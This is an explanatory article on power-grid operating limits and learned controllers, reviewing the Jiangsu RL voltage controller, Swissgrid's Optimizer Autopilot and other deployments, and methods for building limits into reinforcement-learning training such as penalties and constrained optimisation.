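# Keeping learned controllers within safe limits on real power grids

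## What limits must a grid controller respect, and what is a learned controller?

An electric power grid is the network of lines, cables, transformers and substations that carries electricity from generators to consumers. A transmission system operator (TSO) runs the high-voltage part and is responsible for its security. Running a grid safely means keeping a few physical quantities, chiefly line loading, voltage and frequency, within numerical operating limits. Since about 2019, a few operators have tried learned controllers for part of this work. A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from fitting to data or from trial and error in a simulator, rather than from hand-written rules.

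FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), an introduction by staff of the US energy regulator, describes two physical facts that make a grid hard to control. First, storing electricity in bulk is still expensive, so generators have to produce it at the moment someone uses it. Second, alternating current spreads over every available path, with more of it on the paths that resist it less, so operators can't steer it with a valve as they could water. When a line goes out of service, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines. If that overloads one of them, it may go out of service too, and the failures can spread and cause a blackout.

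### The main operating limits

The limit on a power line depends mostly on heat. The heat produced in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, so 10% more current means 21% more heat. In *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, a white paper for machine-learning researchers, Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020) explain that heat makes the metal expand and the line sag, and current can then jump from the line to the ground. The limit, called a thermal rating, changes with the weather because a wire can carry more current when it is cold. PJM (2026), which runs the high-voltage grid in a large part of the eastern United States, keeps tables of ratings by air temperature and by day or night. It also accepts ratings that monitoring equipment updates continuously.

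Grid voltage must stay between an upper and a lower limit. Voltage that is too high can break through insulation in a dangerous arc, and voltage that is too low can harm motors or cause the voltage of a whole region to collapse. Operators control voltage mostly through reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing net work. Because a grid contains many voltage levels, engineers quote voltages in per unit (p.u.), as a fraction of the nominal value. On PJM's 230 kV network, the normal band is 0.95 to 1.05 p.u., or 218.5 to 241.5 kV.

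Both kinds of limit have several levels of severity, each with its own deadline. At the more severe levels, PJM may order load shedding, which means disconnecting customers. The table gives the default rules for actual violations, not for those that a simulation predicts.

| Limit crossed | Line loading | Low voltage at a 230 kV substation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Correct within 15 minutes, no load shedding | Below 0.95 p.u.: within 15 minutes, no load shedding |
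| Emergency | Within 15 minutes, load shedding allowed | Below 0.92 p.u.: within 5 minutes, load shedding if voltage is decaying |
| Load dump | Within 5 minutes, load shedding allowed | Below 0.90 p.u.: immediately, load shedding if collapse threatens |

Frequency measures the balance between generation and demand across the whole interconnected system. It is nominally 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, and it falls when demand exceeds generation. The European Union's 2017 regulation on transmission system operation sets a standard range of 49.95 to 50.05 Hz for continental Europe. After the largest sudden imbalance that operators plan for, the frequency may briefly deviate by 0.8 Hz but must settle within 0.2 Hz of nominal. Kelly and colleagues write that the entire grid would probably collapse at a deviation of roughly 2 Hz. Well before that, relays start disconnecting blocks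 of customers to restore the balance.

N-1 security requires that the grid stay within limits after the loss of any single component, so unlike the other limits, it concerns a state the grid is not in. Suppose two identical parallel lines each carry 60 MW and each have an emergency rating of 100 MW. Neither is overloaded, but if one fails, the other must carry 120 MW, so the operator has to act before a failure happens. When a component does fail, FERC gives operators at most 30 minutes to bring the grid back to a condition in which it could survive the next loss.

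Some grid limits come from physical effects such as sagging wires, failing insulation and vibrating turbine blades. PJM notes that its emergency limits on high voltage typically come from equipment, and its limits on low voltage from the behaviour of the system as a whole. But most published limits include a chosen margin before the physical threshold. PJM's normal band at 500 kV runs from 1.00 to 1.10 p.u. rather than 0.95 to 1.05. For lines between 110 and 300 kV, the EU regulation allows up to 1.118 p.u. in continental Europe but only 1.05 in the Nordic countries. One PJM margin exists purely to help control-room operators. On PJM's more important lines, if an owner calculates the same value for the short-term emergency rating and the load dump rating, the owner must submit an emergency rating at least 3% lower, so that operators see the line approaching that rating first.

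N-1 reflects a choice about which failures to prepare for. PJM does not normally guard against losing both circuits on one tower, but may do so when it declares "conservative operations." The EU rules likewise add such double failures to the list of failures to guard against when weather makes them significantly more likely.

Several limits may be exceeded briefly, for periods set in the rules. EU law uses the term "transitory admissible overloads" for line overloads that do no physical damage as long as they stay within a set size and duration. For voltage, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/1388* (2016) requires large consumers' installations in continental Europe to be able to ride through 1.118 to 1.15 p.u. for a period that the TSO sets between 20 and 60 minutes. Frequency may leave its standard range for up to 15,000 minutes a year, nearly 3% of the time. The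 N-1 requirement does not apply during switching sequences or while operators prepare a remedy.

### Layers of control and their time scales

Several layers of equipment and people enforce these limits, and the fastest are the simplest. Protection works in milliseconds. A relay measures current or voltage, and when the reading crosses a threshold it opens a circuit breaker and disconnects the equipment, whatever any other controller has commanded. Backup relays wait a set time and then act if the fault is still there, usually cutting off a larger area. (A badly chosen threshold can also spread a failure.)

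Local automatic controls act next, beginning to respond within a fraction of a second. A governor on each generator measures the shaft's speed and admits more or less steam, while an automatic voltage regulator raises or lowers the generator's reactive power to hold a voltage set point. The reserves that contain a frequency deviation must be fully active within 30 seconds in continental Europe and within 10 seconds in Great Britain. A central program called automatic generation control adjusts many power plants together, somewhat more slowly.

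Control-room staff act over minutes. They can switch lines in or out, or split a substation to reroute power. These changes to the network's layout, called topology actions, cost almost nothing. Staff can also order generators to change their output, which costs money, and disconnect customers as a last resort. Planners study the next day and schedule maintenance. The learned controllers relevant here mostly work at the control-room layer, above protection and local control, and cannot delay either.

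Control-room operators monitor the grid through an energy management system (EMS). *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021), a report by NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, describes the system's parts. A data-acquisition program gathers measurements from substations and sends commands back. A state estimator combines those measurements with a model of the network to calculate the voltage at every node, including nodes where readings are missing or disagree. Contingency analysis then uses this estimate to simulate failures one by one. EU rules require this analysis at least every 15 minutes.

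Grid software checks these limits by calculating the load flow. It takes the generation and demand at each node and the layout of the network, and solves for the size and angle of the voltage at each node. The angle is how far the alternating wave there runs ahead of or behind a reference. In the solution, the power entering every node equals the power leaving it. The equations in the full AC version are nonlinear, so the program starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly, though occasionally the guesses never settle. Once the voltages are known, the program calculates the flow on each line and compares the results with the limits. To test N-1 security, it removes a component, solves again, and repeats this for each component on the list.

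The DC version is quicker. It ignores line losses and assumes that every voltage is at its nominal value and that angles differ only slightly between neighbouring nodes. The flow on a line is then P = (θ₁ − θ₂) / x, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles at its two ends and x is its reactance, a fixed property of the line. This is often good enough for estimating line loading, but it cannot detect voltage violations because it assumes the voltages instead of calculating them.

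Any of these tools can become unavailable. North American operators reported 220 EMS failures from 2018 to 2020. The median failure lasted about an hour, and in 103 of them operators lost the state estimator or the contingency analysis. NERC found that no failure led to a loss of generation, lines or customers. Still, a controller that takes its inputs from the EMS would have lacked reliable inputs during some of these failures.

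### Reinforcement learning through one example

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error to maximise its total reward, where the reward is a number that scores each action or state. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a voltage controller that was installed in a control centre in Jiangsu province, China. The grid in the study serves the city of Zhangjiagang and has 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators in five power plants. Every five minutes the controller chooses a voltage set point for each plant, and the regulators on the generators adjust their output to hold the voltage there.

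In RL, the state is what the controller receives, here 300 to 500 numbers from the EMS that give the node voltages and line flows. The action is five numbers, one set point per plant, from a range such as 0.9 to 1.1 p.u. The policy is the function that maps the state to the action, here a small neural network. The designers wanted voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 p.u. The action range does not enforce this limit by itself, because it is wider than the limit and restricts the set points rather than the resulting voltages.

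Training takes place in a simulator because mistakes made while learning could disrupt a city's electricity supply. Diao and colleagues trained their policy on snapshots of the real grid, using the same kind of AC load flow program that operators use. The policy outputs set points for a snapshot, the load flow program calculates the resulting voltages, flows and losses, and a formula turns these into a reward. If any voltage or line loading is out of bounds, the reward is a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. If everything is within bounds and line losses fall, the reward is 50 points plus a bonus for the reduction. If losses rise by 2% or more, the penalty is 100 points.

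The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely, and the cycle repeats over thousands of snapshots. The algorithm tries to maximise the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ a factor just below one. Here γ is 0.99, so a reward ten steps away counts for about 90% as much as an immediate one.

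*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows a controller learning on a smaller, simulated grid with 14 nodes and five generators. In an early attempt, the controller set the generators to 1.05, 1.025, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.975 p.u., which cleared only some of the violations. A second set of values cleared the rest. After about 5,000 attempts at different cases, it corrected six violations with a single action. The method is appealing because no engineer had to write a rule linking those violations to that action, but this also means nobody can check such a controller by reading its rules.

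### Why operators want faster help

Wind and solar output changes with the weather, which changes the flows on the grid. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) cites projections for the Netherlands in which electricity use grows by 30% between 2024 and 2033 while the share of controllable sources falls by about 40%. New lines take years to build, so operators run the existing ones closer to their ratings and more often face congestion, in which a line cannot carry all the power that would flow over it.

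Operators search for remedies largely by hand. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written from inside RTE, the French TSO, describes operators who sit before dozens of screens, think of a remedy from experience, and test it in a simulation tool before using it. They can take months to learn an unfamiliar part of the grid, and their experience helps less when the pattern of flows keeps changing.

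Topology actions make the search unmanageable. A test grid with only 36 substations has about 65,000 of them. If one load flow took a hundredth of a second, trying each action once would take 11 minutes, without testing any of them for N-1 security. Two actions in sequence give more than four billion combinations. A trained policy avoids this search during operation because the computation was done in training. The Jiangsu controller, for example, produces its set points in under 20 milliseconds.

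Controllers can also be fast without learning. Conventional optimisation software, some of which vendors also sell as AI, calculates an answer from the grid's equations each time it runs. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the second-place entry in a 2022 competition that grew out of RTE's work used a brute-force search through 314 preselected topology actions, after its developers had failed to do better with RL.

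### Preferences and limits

Low losses and cheap generation are preferences, so an operator will accept slightly higher losses for a large saving elsewhere. Limits cannot be traded off in this way. They determine which actions are permitted, and preferences then rank those actions. Under EU law, a TSO should prefer the remedies that leave the most capacity for trade between market zones, "while satisfying all operational security limits". Diao and colleagues likewise minimise losses, subject to voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 p.u. and no line above 100% of its rating.

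The time allowances described earlier are part of the limits. If equipment may run above its normal rating for fifteen minutes, a sixteenth minute is a violation, however much money it would save. The EU regulation makes one exception, for violations with only local consequences, where the TSO may decide against a remedy that costs money. This accepts less security to save money, but the law defines when the TSO may do so, and the TSO is responsible for the decision.

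Basic RL does not make this distinction. Its reward is a single number, which in the Jiangsu formula combines overloads, voltage violations and losses. Training on that number treats a violation like any other penalty, with a weight set by the formula.

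## Which learned controllers have acted on real grids, and what did they achieve?

The public record is easy to misread because power companies often call a controller "deployed" once it runs in a control room, even if its commands don't reach any equipment, and many call a system AI when machine learning supplies only its forecasts. The best-documented RL policy has produced set points for a real grid in China, but no published result shows a generator following them. The best-documented automatic system, in Switzerland, acts without waiting for approval, but its learned part only predicts what the grid will need, and an optimisation program decides what to do.

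### Jiangsu: a learned policy on live data

The Jiangsu company of State Grid, China's largest grid operator, installed the voltage controller described above in its control centre in November 2019. The neural network makes the whole decision, choosing the voltage set points for the five power plants in the Zhangjiagang grid.

Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, Diao and colleagues collected 7,249 snapshots of this grid, of which 1,019 (14%) had voltage violations. The controller's set points cleared all violations in 1,014 of these and reduced them in the other five. Line losses fell by 3.6% on average. Overall, the controller gave "valid controls" in 99.41% of cases.

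The remaining 0.59% is about 43 snapshots, or roughly one a day over the six weeks. Diao and colleagues do not explain what went wrong in them. The five cases with leftover violations are presumably among the 43. In the other 38 or so, either the voltages were acceptable at the start or the controller corrected them fully. Some of these may only have missed the target of cutting losses by at least 0.5%, which would be harmless. In others, the controller may have overloaded a line or pushed acceptable voltages out of range. An operator who tested each proposal with a load flow program would catch these harmful actions, but a controller acting without that check would carry them out.

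About 40% of the period's snapshots are also missing, since one every five minutes would have given about 12,100 rather than 7,249. Diao and colleagues don't explain why, though they mention that they trained only on snapshots for which the load flow calculation found a solution. If they counted results only for those snapshots, the results may leave out some of the most difficult conditions.

The split between training and test data also made the test easier. The team made extra copies of the snapshots, shuffled them, and set aside 20% for testing. With two copies of each snapshot, about 80% of the test cases would have had an identical copy in the training set, and with three copies about 96%. Even without copies, shuffling can put the snapshot from 10:00 in the test set and those from 9:55 and 10:05 in the training set, and a grid changes little in five minutes. The 99.41% covers the same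 7,249 snapshots from which the team built the training set, although Diao and colleagues describe it as a result of "real-time application", which suggests that each snapshot was new to the controller. It's therefore hard to know how much of the figure reflects performance on unfamiliar conditions.

The results also come from more than one policy. The team ran three training processes side by side, updated them twice a week, and put the best resulting policy into use. This probably helped the controller keep up with changes in the grid, but the policy in use at the end was not the one that produced the first week's results.

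It is unclear whether any generator followed the set points. Diao and colleagues write in one sentence that the controller adjusts them every five minutes, but in their conclusion they describe the evidence as "numerical simulations" in a real-time environment. The most natural reading is that the controller received live data and a load flow program calculated what its set points would have done. The only limit they describe on the controller's actions is the range from which it picks set points. They list coordination with human operators among the difficulties they met but don't say how they handled it.

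They also mention a separate pilot, then under way, in which learned commands would switch capacitors and reactors in a closed loop to regulate voltage in a small zone. This would have been a real test of a learned controller on a live grid, but its outcome does not appear to be public. The Jiangsu company funded the published work and employed two of its nine authors.

### What Swissgrid's Autopilot does

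Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission system operator (TSO), runs Optimizer Autopilot, which has more authority but relies less on learning. It orders balancing energy, which is extra generation or a cut in generation that a TSO buys at short notice when production and consumption differ.

Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap*, published in February 2026, describes the two products the system has to divide the work between. Plants that provide secondary energy follow an automatic signal that Swissgrid sends every second, and they must be able to reach full power within five minutes. Tertiary energy comes in 15-minute blocks. Swissgrid has to order it at least two and a half minutes before a plant starts to change its output, and the plant then has ten minutes to deliver in full. Tertiary energy is usually cheaper, but whoever orders it has to predict the imbalance.

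Swissgrid's project page *Optimizer Autopilot* describes a policy of using tertiary energy first and keeping secondary energy for critical situations. Suppose Switzerland is about to be 200 MW short. If Swissgrid orders no tertiary energy, secondary control automatically supplies all 200 MW at a high price, leaving 200 MW less in reserve if a power plant then fails. If Swissgrid has ordered 150 MW of tertiary energy in time, secondary control supplies only 50 MW. But if the shortage never appears, that order leaves the grid with 150 MW too much, which secondary control has to correct.

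To make this choice, the Autopilot first forecasts the imbalance up to 120 minutes ahead from Swissgrid's own data, outside data and market prices. It then chooses the best activation given the price, the stability of the system and the risk that the forecast is wrong. Swissgrid's *Applied AI and Data* says that machine learning models produce the forecasts. The published descriptions present the activation step as optimisation and don't mention RL. Learning has a much smaller role here than in Jiangsu, which makes errors easier to trace because Swissgrid can compare each forecast with the actual imbalance.

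### How an unpopular tool became automatic

The Optimizer started as several master's theses. In an undated article about the project, Swissgrid says control-room staff were sceptical of the first prototype because they had been activating balancing energy for decades and saw no reason why a machine should do it better. They hardly used it, partly because using it took so much time. Swissgrid then brought interns into the control centre to help, and usage rose.

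At a joint meeting, the teams decided to try letting the advisory tool carry out its own recommendations. By then they had management's attention and a shared goal of making the usage rate as high as possible. They converted the tool between January and May 2025. The *Balancing Roadmap* dates the first use of the Optimizer to May 2024 and the start of autopilot mode to April 2025, while other Swissgrid pages say autopilot started in May.

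The usual argument for an advisory phase is slightly different. It is that staff can watch the recommendations until they have enough evidence to stop approving them one by one. Swissgrid had most of a year to gather such evidence and may well have done so, but in its account it measures progress by how often people used the tool. It gives no figure for how often operators rejected a recommendation, or how often those rejections were correct.

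The system's role is still growing. Swissgrid's *ML & Optimization Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement from April, describes a set of learning and optimisation modules that depend on one another, with an engineer responsible for the real gains and losses of each. Swissgrid also says in the advertisement that it is the first European TSO to run such a system.

### What the Autopilot achieved

In a January media release, Swissgrid (2026) reported that it activated 22% less secondary energy in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. It attributed the drop "partly" to the new tool, and said better solar forecasts by market participants had also reduced the need for balancing energy in general.

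That caution is justified because the Autopilot ran for only six or seven of the ten months, and operators already had the advisory version for most of the same months of 2024. The 2024 baseline was also unusually bad. Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap Schweiz*, the German edition of the roadmap, describes 2024 as the worst year for extreme events in which Swissgrid had to call on every available bid.

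Large imbalances also became rarer. *Active Balancing Meeting* (Loser, 2026), a presentation by Swissgrid staff to market participants, reports 230 imbalances above 500 MW in the first four months of 2024 and 179 in the same months of 2025, a fall of 22%. The entire fall came in April, when autopilot mode began according to the roadmap. The count for January to March rose from 103 to 117. Fewer large imbalances would reduce the need for secondary energy even without the tool, and because the drop came at about the same time as the start of autopilot mode, the published figures do not show how much each contributed.

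The savings are similarly uncertain. Bult and Zumwald, Swissgrid's chairman and chief executive, write in *Swissgrid is ready for the energy future* that the Autopilot has saved "tens of millions of francs". Swissinfo's *Swissgrid reports lower 2025 profit and invests in grids*, a machine-translated agency report, puts the figure at €20 million. Both figures depend on an estimate of what operators would have bought without the tool, which neither source gives. Bult and Zumwald also report that the transmission grid was available 100% of the time in 2025, but this is weak evidence about the quality of the Autopilot's orders because the Autopilot does not switch lines.

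Costs fell much further in 2026, by up to 75% in some months, but Loser attributes this to a price reform. Since January, Swissgrid has rewarded companies whose deviations from schedule help balance the country's grid and charged those whose deviations worsen the imbalance. Imbalances above 500 MW became rare, with 10 in the first four months.

The reform made the Autopilot's task harder. Katja Moehring, the project manager, showed at the same meeting that the imbalance now switches between surplus and shortage 23.5 times a day, up from 19.7. Its autocorrelation, a measure of how well each value predicts the next, fell from 0.85 to 0.72. Traders may now each leave up to 50 MW unbalanced on purpose. The imbalance can jump by more than 150 MW when many traders change position together, and this happens weekly. In one of Moehring's examples, a position on the wrong side made a bad situation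 worse, and Swissgrid had to use its entire secondary reserve.

Swissgrid had prepared for this with automatic selection of the most accurate forecasting model, a new model that can specialise in particular data, and an optimiser that takes more account of risk. Moehring also argued that Swissgrid needs data on the traders' positions to anticipate such jumps. The companies whose behaviour the Autopilot has to forecast respond to prices that depend partly on which energy Swissgrid activates, so a forecaster trained on last year's market has to be checked and updated as the market changes.

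### What limits the Autopilot

The only safeguard Swissgrid describes is human review. Operators keep an overview of the grid and regularly check the results, which is not the same as approving each order. Swissgrid does not mention a cap on how much energy the Autopilot may order, a procedure for overriding it, or a fallback for when its forecasts or input data fail. Such safeguards may well exist, and the control room can probably switch the system off, but nobody outside the company can judge them.

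The market and the other layers of control also limit the Autopilot. It can only activate bids that power companies have submitted, which in early 2026 ranged from 5 to 100 MW each, in 15-minute blocks. If it orders too much or too little, secondary control begins to correct the error within seconds. The primary reserve shared across continental Europe, 3,450 MW in 2026, provides further backup. A bad order therefore usually costs only money, but it becomes a security problem if it uses up the secondary reserve just before a large power plant fails.

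### Reinforcement learning in Xinchang and in coal plants

One report does describe RL giving commands on a live grid. Xinhua's four-paragraph news item *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) covers a pilot on the local distribution grid of Xinchang County in eastern China. On 12 June 2026, solar output there surged, local generation exceeded local demand, and the surplus power flowed in reverse, up towards the higher-voltage network. The RL system ordered hydropower units to stop and automatically changed the "operation mode" of two 35 kV lines and three 10 kV lines, and the reverse flow ended. The change of mode probably means that the system switched the lines to reroute the power.

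If Xinhua's report is accurate, this pilot combines a learned decision with the authority to carry it out, which Jiangsu and Swissgrid have only separately. The published evidence is slight, since Xinhua gives only one successful example from one day. It reports a solar forecast accuracy of 97.2%, but that measures prediction rather than control. The local rate of renewable energy use rose by about 32% in a year, but without a comparison area this could also reflect weather, demand or new equipment. Xinhua does not say how State Grid trained the system, whether a dispatcher could have stopped the commands, or what checked them against the operating limits.

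*DeepThermal* is a system that recommends how to control combustion in coal-fired power stations. It uses offline RL, in which a policy learns from recorded operating data instead of experimenting on the equipment. *DeepThermal* (2021) describes installations and experiments at four large Chinese plants, where operators use the recommendations "for reference" and adjust the plant themselves. The developers report that combustion efficiency rose from about 93%, so the gain could be at most seven percentage points. A bad recommendation would affect one plant's boiler and fuel bill before it affected the grid. TenneT, the Dutch TSO, also leaves the decision to its staff when its GridOptions tool suggests remedies for congestion.

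### Automatic systems that learn only to forecast

Smaller systems often divide the work as Swissgrid does. Alpiq's *Extension of the electricity cost optimisation for the Werdhoelzli wastewater treatment plant* describes a "completely autonomous" control process that reads data from the plant every six seconds. A neural network, the only learned part, forecasts the plant's electricity use and its peaks. An optimisation algorithm then decides when to start the plant's own generators, using a stored model of the plant and a range of possible futures. This description comes from Alpiq, an energy company that sells the service.

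The Finnish company Intergrid works at a larger scale. Nexithon Technologies' *Intergrid's €23.5M Is Lifetime Funding. Autopilot Now Runs 100+ Industrial Sites* (2026) reports that Intergrid's product manages energy at more than 100 factories and other industrial sites, up from just over 70 a year earlier. The product uses hand-written rules for control and adds machine-learning forecasts.

Headlines about AI savings often concern this kind of software, or software with no learned controller at all. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, cites savings at two US power companies of $20 million from optimising which power plants run and up to $100,000 an hour from better forecasting. Both savings may be real, but neither figure is evidence that a learned controller acted. Xinhua reports a trial of about two months in Nantong, Jiangsu, where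 AI algorithms helped to even out the load on low-voltage circuits. They seem to have done this by choosing where to install automatic balancing devices, and Xinhua does not identify the type of algorithm.

### How much authority the systems have

The table lists the controllers from most authority to least. Jiangsu comes last because its published results do not show that a person or a machine applied its set points.

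| System | What it does without approval | Learned part | Known bounds on its actions | Reported result, and who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissgrid's Autopilot | Orders tertiary energy for all of Switzerland | Forecast of the imbalance | Submitted bids; operators review results | 22% less secondary energy, partly due to the tool (operator) |
| Xinchang pilot | Stops hydropower units, changes how local lines operate | Dispatch decisions (RL) | None published | Reverse flow ended on one day (state news agency) |
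| Intergrid | Manages energy at 100+ industrial sites | Forecasts | Hand-written rules | Number of sites (business news site) |
| Werdhölzli treatment plant | Starts the plant's own generators | Forecast of electricity use | Acts only if it cuts costs | Autonomous operation (vendor) |
| *DeepThermal* | Nothing | Combustion settings (offline RL) | Operators make each change | Higher combustion efficiency (developers) |
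| Jiangsu controller | Nothing shown in published results | Voltage set points (RL) | Range of set points | 99.41% valid controls in simulation on live data (developers and operator) |

Much of the newer RL work has not yet been used on real grids. At a Berlin conference in September, Jendrian (2026) demonstrated an RL tool that suggests switching actions to control-room staff after a failure, but the tool had learned on a benchmark network. Sandia, a US national laboratory, tested an AI voltage controller with real inverters and batteries connected to a simulated grid. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, also ran all their tests on models, the largest of which the operator ISO New England uses in production. They described practical deployment as "nascent" and found little empirical research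 on it. Di Shi already knew the best-known example, the Jiangsu controller, because he had worked on it four years earlier.

The public record is also self-selected. Every result in the table comes from a developer, an operator, a vendor or a news outlet, and none from an independent evaluation. A company has much more reason to announce that a controller saves money than that it has switched one off. The closed-loop pilot in Jiangsu may have succeeded and become routine, or it may have ended quietly, and the lack of later reports doesn't show which. None of these sources reports a learned controller causing an outage, but given who wrote them, that is only weak evidence that such controllers are safe.

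## How can a limit be built into training?

The Jiangsu controller learned its voltage limits from a penalty in its reward. Firmer methods give violations a budget separate from the reward, choose a policy whose mathematical form rules out instability, or use learning only to tune the settings of a standard control rule. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that guarantee a limit from those that only encourage a policy to respect it. It puts penalties and the most common form of constrained RL in the second group. It also reports that training on real equipment is rare and mostly happens in low-risk settings such as building energy management. Every experiment below ran in simulation.

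Most of these experiments concern volt-VAR control, which keeps voltages in range on a local distribution network by adjusting reactive power, transformer taps and capacitors. A tap sets a transformer's voltage ratio, and each tap change wears the equipment a little.

### Penalties in the reward

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a limit is broken. In the version that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control*, use, the reward at each step is

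r = −(power losses) − c × (total voltage outside the limits)

With an upper limit of 1.05 p.u., a node at 1.06 p.u. adds 0.01 to the total. If the penalty weight c is too low, violations remain wherever correcting them would lower the rest of the reward by more than the penalty. Liu and colleagues write that learning gets worse or becomes unstable if c is too high. Su and colleagues add that the policy may become so cautious that it stops exploring useful actions.

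Designers also have to decide what to penalise. Gao and Yu (2022), in *A Reinforcement Learning-based Volt-VAR Control Dataset and Testing Environment*, offer four ready-made rewards. Two penalise any voltage deviation from 1.00 p.u., and the other two penalise only the number of nodes outside 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. The first kind gives the policy feedback at every step but also rewards corrections that no limit requires. The second kind matches the limit but penalises a tiny violation as much as a dangerous one. Gao and Yu warn that a neural network may choose unsafe actions in some states whichever reward it was trained on.

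Wang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Off-policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Volt-VAR Control*, measured how much the penalty weight matters. They trained soft actor-critic (SAC), an RL algorithm that needs relatively little data because it reuses stored experience. They tried three fixed penalties per node and hour of violation, and compared the results with those of the constrained version described below. Their simulated feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation to customers, had 4, 34 and 123 nodes. Demand came from a year of hourly smart-meter readings in London, with ten weeks held back for testing. Energy losses cost $40 per MWh and each tap step cost $0.10.

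| Training method | Violations a week (4 / 34 / 123 nodes) | Weekly cost of losses and switching (4 / 34 / 123 nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1,020 / 1,815 / 341 | $112.92 / $36.50 / $53.67 |
| Penalty of $0.10 | 69 / 11 / 8 | $125.49 / $39.92 / $58.19 |
| Penalty of $1 | 0.27 / 0.58 / 0 | $128.03 / $45.31 / $59.10 |
| Constrained SAC | 0.18 / 0.06 / 0 | $126.40 / $42.33 / $57.43 |

A penalty of $0.10 equals the cost of one tap step, so leaving a node out of range for an hour is cheaper than moving two taps to correct it. With a $1 penalty, the violations nearly disappear, and on the largest feeder this costs only $0.91 a week more than with the $0.10 penalty. Nobody knows the right penalty in advance because it depends on the feeder, the prices and the demand. Testing each candidate takes a full training run.

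### Constraints with a separate budget

Constrained RL measures violations separately from the reward. Its usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds a cost c at each step and a budget d to the states, actions and rewards of ordinary RL:

maximise J_r = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]
subject to J_c = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all the conditions the controller may meet and over any randomness in its choices. In Wang and colleagues' study, the reward covers losses and switching, the cost is the number of nodes outside the voltage range, and the budget is zero. An engineer decides how many violations are acceptable instead of choosing how heavily to penalize each one.

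Most constrained RL solves this problem through the Lagrangian, which combines the two sums into one:

L = J_r − λ(J_c − d)

The multiplier λ is again a price on violations, but the training procedure adjusts it:

1. Start with some value of λ, often zero.
2. Train the policy for a while on the combined reward r − λc.
3. Estimate the policy's expected cost J_c.
4. Change λ to λ + δ(J_c − d), or to zero if that is negative, and go back to step 2. The step size δ is a small positive number.

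Suppose the budget is 2, λ is 1 and δ is 0.05. If the policy's expected cost is 10, λ rises to 1 + 0.05 × 8 = 1.4. If the retrained policy has an expected cost of 4, λ rises again, to 1.5. Once the expected cost falls to 1, below the budget, λ drops to 1.45 and training penalizes cost slightly less.

The Lagrangian method is therefore a penalty method that adjusts the penalty weight during training. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that it converges to the best policy within the budget, but only in the limit of infinite data. Wang and colleagues cite a weaker guarantee, that the method finds a locally optimal policy within the budget, under three assumptions. The total reward must be bounded. Every local minimum of the expected cost must lie within the budget, which is hard to check for a neural network. The step sizes must shrink over time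 in a prescribed way, with those for λ becoming negligible relative to those for the policy. Wang and colleagues use constant step sizes in their experiments, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

None of this rules out violations during training. Wang and colleagues start with λ at zero, so at first the policy receives no penalty for breaking a limit, and the penalty rises only after violations have occurred.

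The constrained SAC did slightly better than the $1 penalty. On the 4-node feeder, it averaged one violation every five or six weeks instead of one every four, and saved $1.63 a week. The comparison included only three fixed penalties, so another value might have done equally well. The main benefit of the constrained SAC is that nobody had to search for a good penalty value.

Conventional optimisation is a harder baseline to beat. A program that solved the problem afresh for each hour had no violations on any feeder, though its costs were 5 to 17% higher than those of constrained SAC. Wang and colleagues gave it the advantage of knowing the true future demand and having an accurate model of the network, which many utilities lack. A version that planned 24 hours ahead beat constrained SAC on the smallest feeder but found no solution within four hours on the other two.

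Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) applies the budget within each update instead of through a penalty in the reward. Each update picks the change that most improves the reward while keeping the new policy close to the old one and its predicted cost within the budget. If the current policy is already over budget, the update reduces the cost first. In theory, once training reaches a policy within the budget, every later policy stays within it too, so the guarantee covers the rest of training as well as the final policy.

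However, it depends on accurate estimates of the cost, which need a lot of data. On the 4-node feeder, CPO took about 500,000 hourly samples (57 years of operation) to reach stable performance, while constrained SAC took about 10,000 (14 months). Averaged over five training runs, CPO still produced 9.6, 27.3 and 1.1 violations a week on the three feeders.

### What an expected-cost constraint permits

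Suppose a controller acts every five minutes and may break a limit in 0.1% of intervals. A year has 105,120 intervals, so the budget is about 105 of them, or 8.8 hours. (With γ = 0.99, the matching discounted budget is d = 0.001 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.1.)

This constraint doesn't limit the size of a violation, since a voltage of 1.051 p.u. counts the same as one of 1.20 p.u. It also allows all 8.8 hours of violations to fall on one winter day. And because the budget applies to an average, an unlucky year can exceed it.

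Penalizing violations in proportion to their size helps only partly, because a hundred violations of 0.001 p.u. add up to the same penalty as one violation of 0.1 p.u. A yearly total also can't account for PJM's deadlines, which get shorter as a violation gets worse.

Some real limits are budgets, such as Europe's yearly allowance for frequency outside the standard range. Su and colleagues consider such cumulative constraints reasonable for planning, storage and some limits that allow brief excursions, but they write that most grid constraints must hold at every instant.

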